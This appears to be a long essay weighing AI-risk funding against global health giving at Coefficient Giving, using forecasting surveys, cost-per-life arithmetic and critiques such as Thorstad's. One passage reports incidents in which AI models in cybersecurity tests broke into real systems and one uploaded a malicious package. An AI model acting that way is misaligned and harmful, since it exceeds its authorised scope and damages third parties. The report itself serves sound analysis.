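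The wording of the question matters even more, at least for the public. The institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was 5%. It then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal says this looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first numbers that come to mind. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less suggestible, which seems likely, but the tournament did not test this.

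By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, but that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 25%, and the superforecasters 10%.

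This is weak evidence against the superforecasters' low estimates of risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that people's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups also expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. The results give a funder good reason to distrust forecasts of slow AI progress, but little guidance on whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

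For a more recent survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely an AI-related catastrophe would be under different rates of AI progress. It defined a catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. This fivefold difference is much smaller than the differences between individuals in 2022, so people who agree about how fast AI is improving can still disagree greatly about what it will do.

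### Whether the probabilities can guide a funder

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to someone who doubts it. Insurers count similar events, but nothing similar to losing control of a superintelligent AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and government will develop. That leaves the forecaster with only personal judgement, and judgements of AI risk vary by factors of a hundred or more.

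A good track record would not show that a forecaster's estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell which of the two was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Some scoring rules also set no limit on the penalty for underestimating a risk. If a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, their score can never recover, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number from the high end of their range.

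Narayanan and Kapoor restrict their conclusion to public policy, because a government that limits what people may do with AI owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They allow that forecasts may help private decision makers. A foundation that pays for safety research does not restrict anyone's freedom, so the argument about legitimacy applies to it only when it funds campaigns for regulation. The argument about evidence, however, applies to all its AI grants.

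One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is tiny or, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, that restrictions on AI would make it worse. This seems right, and it means that unreliable forecasts are a poor reason to give AI risk no funding and a better reason to prefer grants that would be worth making across a wide range of estimates. That is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend to governments.

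Another reader pointed out that a decision maker needs to know how much an action would change the risk. For climate change, one can compare a policy with a world where nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so that they can sell them. Coefficient Giving therefore could not work out what its grants achieve even from a perfect forecast of AI catastrophe.

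### Why the highest estimate is probably too high

Anyone who ranks options by uncertain estimates and picks the top one will tend to be disappointed, because options reach the top partly on merit and partly through overestimation. This problem, known as the optimizer's curse, arises even if the estimates are unbiased on average, and it grows with the size of the errors.

Suppose that the true values of causes and the errors in estimating them both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The true values have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, and the errors have a standard deviation of two orders. The variances are then 1 and 4, so only a fifth of the variance in the estimates reflects real differences. If a cause's estimate is four orders above average, the best guess of its true value is a fifth of that, or 0.8 orders above average. The cause looked 10,000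 times as good as a typical one but is probably about six times as good, a correction by a factor of about 1,600.

A funder who maximises expected value should correct by less, because the true value is still uncertain and the chance that it is very high raises the average to about 53 times that of a typical cause. The correction is then about 190. The next table compares this cause with one that has much better evidence but a far lower estimate.

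| | Speculative cause | Well-evidenced cause |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 2 orders of magnitude | Half an order |
| Estimate, in multiples of a typical cause | 10,000 | 100 |
| Best guess after correction | 6 | 40 |
| Expected value after correction | 53 | 68 |

The speculative cause looked 100 times better, but after correction it comes second on either measure. This example illustrates the sceptic's complaint about buckets. If staff compare speculative grants only with one another, the correction barely changes the ranking. The correction matters most when they compare AI with malaria.

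titotal built a simulation to see how large the effect might be for existential threats. An imaginary researcher assesses 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law, in which threats at least ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare, and the researcher's errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. After thousands of runs, the threat that ranked first was typically overestimated by a factor of more than 50,000. titotal chose the power law because earthquakes, wars and many other hazards roughly follow one, and based the errors on the spread of answers in expert surveys.

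The result depends heavily on these choices, as titotal acknowledges. With ten threats instead of 100, the overestimate falls to about 1,000. titotal says the true figure could be orders of magnitude higher or lower than 50,000, and does not conclude that people should ignore the threats.

A commenter called dan.pandori thought the assumptions explained the whole result, because the model allows too little variation in the real threats and too much in the errors. titotal then tried a run with more variation in the threats and less in the errors, and the median overestimate was still over 100. The commenter admitted having little basis for expecting smaller errors, but the objection about the threats is harder to dismiss. In the standard version, the lowest true probability is one in ten million, and there is only about one chance in a thousand that any of the 100 threats really has a 1% chance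 of ending humanity. People who worry about AI believe it is such a threat, but the model nearly rules this out before the imaginary researcher has looked at any evidence.

Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that AI did not come to people's attention by ranking first in a comparison of causes. Several thinkers worried about it before anyone attached numbers to it, and the arguments or the technology's progress later persuaded others. titotal suspects that one early overestimate spread through a closely connected community. That may explain part of the agreement within effective altruism, but it explains the views of researchers outside it less convincingly. AlexChalk (2025) notes in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that a large survey of published AI researchers found a median estimate of about 5% for the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

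The optimizer's curse alone does not justify diversification. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, correcting them lowers the numbers but keeps their order, so the top cause is still the best choice. Jack_S added that a very uncertain cause can be worth funding because research might show whether it deserves far more money or none. This argument supports an initial AI budget better than a permanent one. A funder who pays for research on this basis has to say what findings would lead it to spend less.

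### How much of the future is at stake

Even if forecasters had the probability of an AI catastrophe right, Thorstad argues, strong longtermists might greatly exaggerate what humanity would lose. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that adding happy people to the world is good, but still finds estimates of the loss too large.

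He begins by distinguishing risk in one century from risk over all of time. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, and argued that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. This works only if the cut applies to the total risk over all ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. This seemingly tiny reduction therefore requires making each century about 100,000 times safer, and people alive now have little control over most of those centuries.

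Greaves and MacAskill largely avoid this mistake because their estimate for AI concerns the coming century. Thorstad's next objection, about background risk, applies more strongly to their estimate. People who survive AI may still die out from something else. If ten billion people live in each century and the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect about 40 billion future lives. At 1%, it can expect about a trillion. Both numbers are well below Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure of 100 trillion.

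Thorstad reworks a published estimate for biosecurity to show how background risk affects cost-effectiveness. The most favourable version of the estimate had put the cost of saving a year of life at $5 or less. If the background risk is 20% per century and the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, well above the benchmark of about $100 that he uses for good health charities. If the background risk is 1%, the cost is still $50 or less, which beats the benchmark. The more dangerous advocates believe the world will remain, therefore, the less they gain by removing one danger.

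His remaining objection is that the calculations assume the Earth, or the galaxy, will hold as many people as it can. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then shrink, because people are having fewer children even where they could afford more. If the birth rate settled at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. Slower population growth also matters if humanity settles space. Thorstad takes a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and changes it so that each colony needs a thousand years to fill up before sending out settlers. Long-term work then beats health work only if extinction risk is below about 0.15% per century, compared with 1.3% without this delay.

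### Replies to Thorstad

In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked other effective altruists for an answer to Thorstad's paper, which had been out for almost two years. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) gave one that December in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. He argued that Thorstad's corrections lower the expected number of future lives by a few orders of magnitude, but that a small chance of a very long and safe future is enough to offset the reduction. For example, a 1% chance that the risk falls to almost nothing and 100 trillion people get to live would add a trillion expected lives, 25 times the 40 billion that Thorstad's figures give at 20% risk.

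The risk might fall over time. Mathers suggests that most dangers other than AI threaten a civilisation on one planet, so one with dozens of colonies would be very hard to wipe out. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that humanity faces the danger from superintelligent AI only once, whereas it faces asteroids in every century. If humanity survives the transition, a benign AI might also protect it from other threats. On this view, lowering AI risk this century lowers the total risk over all time, and Thorstad's first two objections are much weaker for AI in particular.

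The same reply works against the population forecasts. They assume that people will keep deciding whether to have children much as they do now, and Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his calculations. A funder who assigns even a small probability to a much larger population will still calculate a large expected number of lives.

Thorstad answers that each of these hopeful claims needs evidence, and that being unable to rule one out does not justify giving it a probability of 1%. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* thinks he gives too little weight to the possibility that his own models are wrong. Both points have merit, but the second again relies on a small chance of an enormous payoff. If the value of AI work depends mainly on a 1% chance that the future is unusually safe, a funder who distrusts speculation has even more reason to limit funding for it. Mathers thinks very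 low future risk is more plausible than Thorstad does, but has some sympathy for his suggestion that people should stop trusting estimates that keep proving so fragile.

### Combining the doubts

Someone can accept some of these criticisms and reject others. The table shows the expected number of lives that $100 of AI work saves, assuming, as Greaves and MacAskill do, that $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes. The columns use the population forecast, the future with a background risk of 1% per century, and Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure. The same $100 spent on mosquito nets saves 0.025 lives.

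| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 30 billion future lives | 1 trillion | 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, the AI experts' median | 0.9 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 0.38%, the superforecasters' median | 0.11 | 3.8 | 380 |
| 0.1%, Greaves and MacAskill's assumption | 0.03 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.0019%, the experts' median divided by 1,600 | 0.0006 | 0.02 | 1.9 |

AI work does better than nets in every column of the first three rows, though only just in one case. Thorstad's smaller populations do not reverse this result by themselves. The correction for the optimizer's curse does not reverse it either if the future is as large as Greaves and MacAskill assume, but nets do better when both criticisms are right.

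Even then, AI might keep a substantial share. Under Karnofsky's rule for diminishing returns, a funder who expects to save 0.02 lives through AI work and 0.025 through nets would give AI about 40% of the money. If the AI estimate fell to 0.0006 lives, AI would get less than half a percent. The sceptics therefore have a strong case against giving AI nearly all the money, but they would need to be right about several uncertain things at once to justify cutting its share to almost zero.

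Every figure in the table also depends on the assumption that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes. If it prevents only 0.01%, the figures fall by a factor of 100, and AI work does worse than nets throughout the first column.

### What people have now observed

Some steps in the argument for AI risk no longer depend on speculation. AI systems have improved much faster than most participants in the 2022 tournament expected, and there is evidence that models can do real damage outside the limits their developers intended.

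Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems outside the cybersecurity tests they were taking. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to hide it in these four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

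These cases are direct evidence that current models can break into systems and that developers' precautions can fail. They also suggest that a model may carry on with a task when there is good reason to stop. The problem has appeared at several companies, so one developer's carelessness is a poor explanation. But the testers had asked the models to attack something, and the models had been told, or had inferred, that the targets were not real. The cases do not show an AI system pursuing its own aims, resisting shutdown, or seeking power over people.

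Estimating the risk of large AI disasters from small incidents, as astronomers do with asteroids, can be very unreliable. titotal illustrates this with a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. Extending the trend in deaths to the whole human population gives a three in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years, but titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously because it extrapolates seven orders of magnitude beyond the data. There are far fewer AI incidents to extrapolate from, and future AI systems may differ from today's more than future terrorists differ from past ones.

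Smaller disasters are easier to forecast, and the forecasts are easier to check. In the 2026 survey, which closed before Anthropic's disclosures, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the superforecasters gave 70%. A funder could cite harms of this size to justify some work on testing and securing AI systems, without estimating the risk of extinction.

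The rest of the case is still inference. Nobody has observed whether more capable systems would seek control, whether people would notice in time, or whether losing control would be permanent. The incidents also don't show how much a safety grant reduces any of these dangers. Coefficient Giving can learn more about that from its own grants, for example by checking whether the tests and safeguards it pays for catch failures that developers would otherwise have missed.

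## AI risk judged by the lives of people alive today

Most of the calculations so far have counted people who do not exist yet. But if AI could kill everyone within the next few decades, most of the victims would be people alive now, and preventing that would save lives in the same sense that mosquito nets do. A near-termist can accept this argument without changing any moral beliefs. The argument is therefore awkward for worldview diversification, which budgets AI and malaria separately partly because the two causes are supposed to appeal to people with different beliefs.

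### An argument without future generations

In the 2018 Open Philanthropy update that proposed the buckets, Karnofsky remarked in passing that a big enough cut in global catastrophic risk could be worth its cost for the current generation's sake alone, and so could do well on the near-termist view. One version of that view was limited to about the next 50 years, and a footnote suggested leaving out benefits that depend on a radical change in society, such as a population far above current projections. These limits exclude the settled galaxies and digital minds of the longtermist case, but they don't exclude the deaths of eight billion people in a catastrophe in the 2030s.

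Karnofsky later went a little further in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He wrote that the risks from advanced AI are so big and so neglected that they would deserve attention even if estimates of how many people they might affect were much lower. He was less convinced that people should work on such risks if they were very small.

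The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, thought that effective altruists made AI risk needlessly difficult to introduce by starting with the moral status of people in the year 30,000. Cotra's forecasts at the time gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, so AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He believed that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would rarely disagree in practice, since both mainly want humanity to get through the coming century. By his estimate, a one in a million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for $30 million. He doubted that the two sides would ever have to argue over such a case, because $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million.

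Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, made a similar case. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and cared more about people alive now than about distant generations, but found that this made almost no difference to what he should work on. He argued in *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk* (2022) that prioritising extinction risks is justified if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance.

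Several readers objected that a large risk is not necessarily one that money can reduce. One pointed out that many people in the field doubt that most safety research lowers the risk, and that some fear careless work could raise it. People who campaign against factory farming could also reply that their problem is just as important and neglected. These objections are fair, because Nanda did not estimate what a dollar achieves, and Alexander only guessed that $30 million would lower the risk by more than one in a million.

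### What it costs to save a living person

Suppose spending $1 billion on AI risk lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, this saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the best global health charities save a life for $5,000, the same $1 billion spent on health saves 200,000 lives, a quarter as many. The two save the same number if $1 billion spent on AI risk lowers the chance of extinction by only 0.0025 points, or one in 40,000.

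The health figure used in the table, $4,500 per life saved, is fairly solid. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives average costs per life saved, for grants made from 2022 to 2024, of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for vaccination incentives and $5,500 for mosquito nets. Some net grants cost less than that average. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo should avert 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. The break-even point for AI ranges from 0.0023 percentage points, if the alternative is nets at $5,500, to 0.0036, if it is vitamin A.

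| Fall in extinction risk from $1 billion | Living people saved, in expectation | Cost per life | Compared with a charity at $4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | $125 | 36 times as good |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | $1,250 | 3.6 times as good |
| 0.0028 | 222,000 | $4,500 | Equal |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | $12,500 | About a third as good |
| 0.0001 | 8,000 | $125,000 | About 4% as good |

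When Greaves and MacAskill argued for strong longtermism, they assumed that AI work would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. By their own cautious figures, AI work costs almost three times as much as health charities do per living person saved, so their argument for AI depends on future generations. Replacing their 0.1% chance of catastrophe with the AI experts' median of 3% lowers the cost of AI work to about $420 per living person saved, and the superforecasters' 0.38% lowers it to about $3,300.

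Nobody has measured the effect of the $1 billion, and there is no control group to compare against, because there is only one world. The published figures are guesses, even in the most careful attempt to test the argument, Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022). Lifland estimated that AI work saves a living person for $375. He started from an estimate, already several years old, that another $100 million a year would cut AI risk by 1%, and assumed 30 years of spending and a total risk of 10%. He could not tell whether the original 1% meant a hundredth of the risk or a full percentage point. He chose a hundredth of the risk, and the other reading would have given $37.50 a life.

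Lifland's other figure, $125 to $1,250 for reducing existential risk in general, came from a proposal for a fund that would aim to lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $100 million to $1 billion. The $1,250 in the example above is therefore at the expensive end of one proposed fund's target range. Lifland later added that the estimate should perhaps be made moderately less favorable, because it partly reflected measures such as refuges, which might let humanity recover from a catastrophe but would not save most of the people alive when it happened.

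Lifland estimated that saving the equivalent of one human life costs about $450 through animal welfare work and $4,500 through GiveWell's charities. Since many of these numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, he concluded that the causes are roughly equally cost-effective for someone who ignores future people, and that strongly prioritizing existential risk probably requires caring about them. A commenter thought even this overrated AI work, because the field will probably spend tens of billions of dollars over the next few decades and the later money may do 10 to 100 times less good than the first billion. That would raise Lifland's $375 estimate for AI risk to between $3,750 and $37,500, which is at best slightly cheaper than the health charities.

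The case is weaker still for near-termists who give weight to animals. Alexander asked in the same discussion whether the estimate included the possibility that an AI catastrophe would end all animal suffering and pleasure. Someone who thinks farm animals mostly have terrible lives might be unsure whether the effect on animals adds to the loss or reduces it.

### What governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue for preventing catastrophes for the sake of people alive today, using the method that American agencies use to judge road safety rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war, they get a 17% chance of one within a century. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about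 a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the decade that would cost less than $400 billion and, in their judgement, lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. American agencies value a life by how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, or how much extra pay they demand for a small increase. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million per life, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive, so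 the package passes the cost-benefit test even if nobody born later counts.

On these figures, the benefits are only 1.6 times the costs, which leaves little room for the overruns common in government projects. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk is more realistic, which would raise the ratio above five. They support the 0.1 point figure with a thought experiment, in which they consider all the ways the world might turn out, given what we know, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This judgement is plausible, but it is not backed by any experiment or record of past programmes.

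Passing a government's cost-benefit test is also much easier than being more cost-effective than a malaria charity. The package costs about $2.2 million for each American it saves. If we count everyone in the world, it saves five million people at $80,000 each, about 18 times the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities. Even if the package reduced risk by 0.5 points, the cost per life would be $16,000, still above GiveWell's. Lifland made this objection to an earlier version of Shulman's argument, saying that a donor who can give anywhere in the world should compare AI with the best opportunity available rather than with what the American government will pay to save an American.

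Shulman and Thornley do not estimate the effect of the AI measures separately, so AI work might still be the most cost-effective part of the package. Most of the money goes to pandemic defences, and at most $10 billion goes to AI. To save lives at $4,500 each, that $10 billion would have to lower the risk by 0.044 percentage points. This is nearly half the reduction they conservatively estimate for the whole package, which costs forty times as much.

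Economists have reached similar conclusions about how much safety is worth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner acting for all of society, who would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe. This holds even on the very low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts warnings of catastrophe. The result is a good argument for public spending on AI safety if that spending works. A foundation choosing between AI grants and malaria nets also needs to know how much its own money would reduce the risk.

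### How soon AI might arrive

The timing of a catastrophe matters more to this argument than to the longtermist one. A catastrophe in 2080 would destroy nearly as much of the vast future that longtermists value as one in 2030, but it would kill fewer of the people alive today, because most of today's adults will have died of other causes by then.

Current forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. Lee (2026) compares several in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026, and their median date was 2050. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The *State of AI Report*, an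 annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted in October that AGI would arrive in 2027 but did not define it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, has quickly moved its forecasts earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By November, all the group's forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. As defined in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company with such a system would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters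 changed their estimates after METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

People who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to give the 2050 median less weight, though 18 months is much shorter than the period the forecasts cover. These forecasts also don't address how likely a catastrophe is once the technology arrives.

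Alexander Berger, who spent most of his time at Coefficient Giving on global health, at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as easy to reduce as his colleagues thought, but he has since changed his mind. In the organisation's annual letter of March 2026, he admitted that people with short timelines, who expect transformative AI within a few years, had predicted much more accurately than he had. He had begun each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down. He added that extrapolating from a run of fast progress is also how people inflate bubbles. The organisation has put Claire Zabel in charge of preparing for short timelines, and its funding for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

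In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said the original reason for working on AI was "a low probability, but a really big outcome", and the early bets now look "quite prescient". He has changed his mind about how fast AI is improving. Neither the letter nor the interview contains the claim that AI grants save living people more cheaply than malaria grants do.

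We can work out roughly how much the date matters. Suppose the world's people are evenly spread in age from 0 to 80 and would all otherwise die at 80. Coefficient Giving's health staff will pay up to about $100 to save a year of healthy life, so $1 billion has to save about ten million of those years. The next table shows how much $1 billion must lower the risk of an AI catastrophe to meet that standard, counting only people alive today.

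| When the catastrophe would come | Years lost by the average person alive today | Fall in risk needed from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 35 | 0.0036 percentage points |
| In 25 years | 19 | 0.0066 |
| In 50 years | 6 | 0.022 |

If $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 points, AI work meets the health standard for a catastrophe 5 or 25 years away but not for one 50 years away. The expert panel's median date for AGI, 2050, is 24 years away, so the argument holds even on that forecast if catastrophe follows soon afterwards. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the organisation relaxed the standard in July 2026, from about $50 per year of healthy life to $100. This halved the effect an AI grant would need to compete.

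Short timelines also make grants less effective, because researchers have less time to find something useful and persuade companies to adopt it. A catastrophe in five years would take about 1.9 times as many years of life from people alive today as one in 25 years. But if money spent now is only half as effective at preventing the earlier catastrophe as the later one, it saves no more years of life in expectation.

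### What happens to the buckets

In 2018, the difference in time horizon helped keep money for AI separate from money for malaria. If AI grants also do better than global health grants by near-termist standards, the staff of the near-termist bucket should start making them, and dividing money between worldviews no longer protects global health funding by itself.

How much money would move from global health to AI depends almost entirely on how many lives additional AI spending would save, which nobody has measured. Suppose the last dollar of a $1 billion annual AI budget saves people alive today at $1,250 each, while health charities can save lives at $4,500 each however much they receive. Under Karnofsky's rule for diminishing returns, the AI budget would have to grow to about $6.2 billion a year before another dollar did as much good in health. That is about three times what Smith reports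 Coefficient Giving was on track to give to all causes in 2026, so near-termists would have to send their whole bucket to AI. But if the guess of $1,250 is raised tenfold to $12,500, a change well within Lifland's range of error, they should send nothing.

Coefficient Giving has used short AI timelines as a reason to spend its health money faster. It raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion mainly because it expects Good Ventures and other donors to give much more in future. A secondary reason was that transformative AI, if managed safely, could make the world so much richer that it would need less health aid. A fixed sum for health therefore does more good if spent before then. This reasoning affects when to spend the health budget, but leaves open whether some of it should go to AI.

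Near-termists and longtermists might also want different AI grants. In a comment on Alexander's post, MacAskill called any agreement between the two sides "very fragile". He worried that people who care only about the present generation might decide to speed up AI because safe AI could benefit them enormously. The arithmetic supports his worry. About 60 million people die each year. If safe AI would prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths, which equals the expected deaths among people alive today from a 0.375 percentage point risk of extinction. A near-termist should therefore support a one-year delay only if it lowers the risk by more than that, whereas by Bostrom's reasoning a reduction of a single percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Both would fund research that makes AI safer without slowing it down, but they could disagree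 about whether to campaign for a pause.

### Whether near-termists have a reason to refuse

A near-termist might answer that AI already has plenty of money. Longtermist staff value an AI grant far more than near-termists do, so if their bucket is big enough, they should already have funded every AI grant a near-termist would want. Cotra's 2021 estimate for the longtermists' last dollar was $200 trillion per world saved. That comes to $25,000 for each of eight billion people, more than five times the cost of saving someone through GiveWell's charities. If longtermists spend until they reach that point, near-termists should find no AI grants left that they want to fund.

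This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Cotra expected AI work to do better than that figure, and the reply assumes that staff have already funded everything down to the weakest grants they would accept. Berger's letter, however, says that funding still falls well short of the opportunities across the organisation's causes. If some AI grants would save people alive today for less than $4,500 each and the longtermist budget cannot cover them, near-termists have a reason to fund them.

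Others would answer that near-termism is about more than timing. Karnofsky's 2018 description included a suspicion of radical conclusions drawn from speculation, and an estimate of how far $1 billion lowers extinction risk is speculative even if the extinction would happen next year. The 50-year rule only partly reflects this suspicion. An AI catastrophe would be observable within 50 years, but if none happens, nobody will be able to tell whether a particular grant prevented it. A health charity, by contrast, can compare villages that received bed nets with villages that did not.

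How much this should count against AI depends on how strictly the health staff apply the same standard to their own grants. By Coefficient Giving's own account, they also make risky grants for policy and research, and no trial can show in advance whether a campaign will change a law. It would be fair to discount weak evidence in both fields. A discount as large as GiveWell's for deworming, a factor of about eight, would raise the $1,250 estimate for saving a life through AI work to $10,000, making health charities more cost-effective. The same discount would raise Lifland's $375 estimate to $3,000, and AI work would still be more cost-effective. Distrust of speculation therefore defeats only some versions of the present-lives argument, unless near-termists refuse to use such estimates at all.

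Karnofsky warned in 2018 that Open Philanthropy's near-termist, human-centred giving could turn out to be highly unconventional, and that some work on catastrophic risks might qualify on near-termist, human-centred grounds alone. This was one of his reasons for setting aside about 10% of the money for straightforward charity. Staff would judge these grants by how many people they helped and by how much, using estimates that avoided exotic claims and a high risk of self-deception. An AI grant could not easily qualify, even if a calculation showed it saving lives at $100 each.

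The reserve is a direct answer to the argument, but it protects only a tenth of the money. The $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 is far more than the reserve would have required, though the organisation describes it as a one-off surge. Its leaders also disagree about whether such grants deserve special treatment. Berger sees GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modestly valuable extra form of worldview diversification, while Otis Reid, who leads the health work, thinks the ordinary cost-effectiveness standard already accounts for their advantages. On Reid's view, plain charity has no protection beyond its score, so the present-lives argument could justify moving its funding to AI unless AI grants scored worse or staff did not score the two together.

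## What the spending record shows about AI's share and diminishing returns

Judging whether AI gets too much of Coefficient Giving's money requires knowing how much it gets and what the latest dollars achieve. The organisation's annual reports don't divide giving by worldview, so outsiders have to work out the shares from those reports, budget announcements and a grants database.

### AI's share of the money

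AI grants began in 2015 and stayed a small part of the total for years. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites an analysis in which AI safety received $336 million of the $2.8 billion given from 2017 to 2024, or about 12%. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky gave a combined figure of well over $100 million for six programmes, including AI, biosecurity and farm animals, plus about $70 million for GiveWell's charities and related grants. The next table gives approximate shares for the three latest years.

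| Year | Total | AI | Biosecurity | GiveWell's recommendations | Everything else, including animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $650 million | 26% | 5% | 13% | 56% |
| 2025 | $1 billion | 35% | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| 2026, forecast | $2.6 billion | 38% | 6% | 38% | 18% |

The AI and biosecurity columns use Coefficient Giving's own totals. Coefficient Giving doesn't mention policy grants in its description of the AI total, so AI's real share may be higher. The 2024 figure for GiveWell's recommendations is the $87 million in Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. The 2025 figure is the $100 million a year that Berger and Oehlsen had promised in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*. The last column is the remainder, including other health work, science, housing and farm animals.

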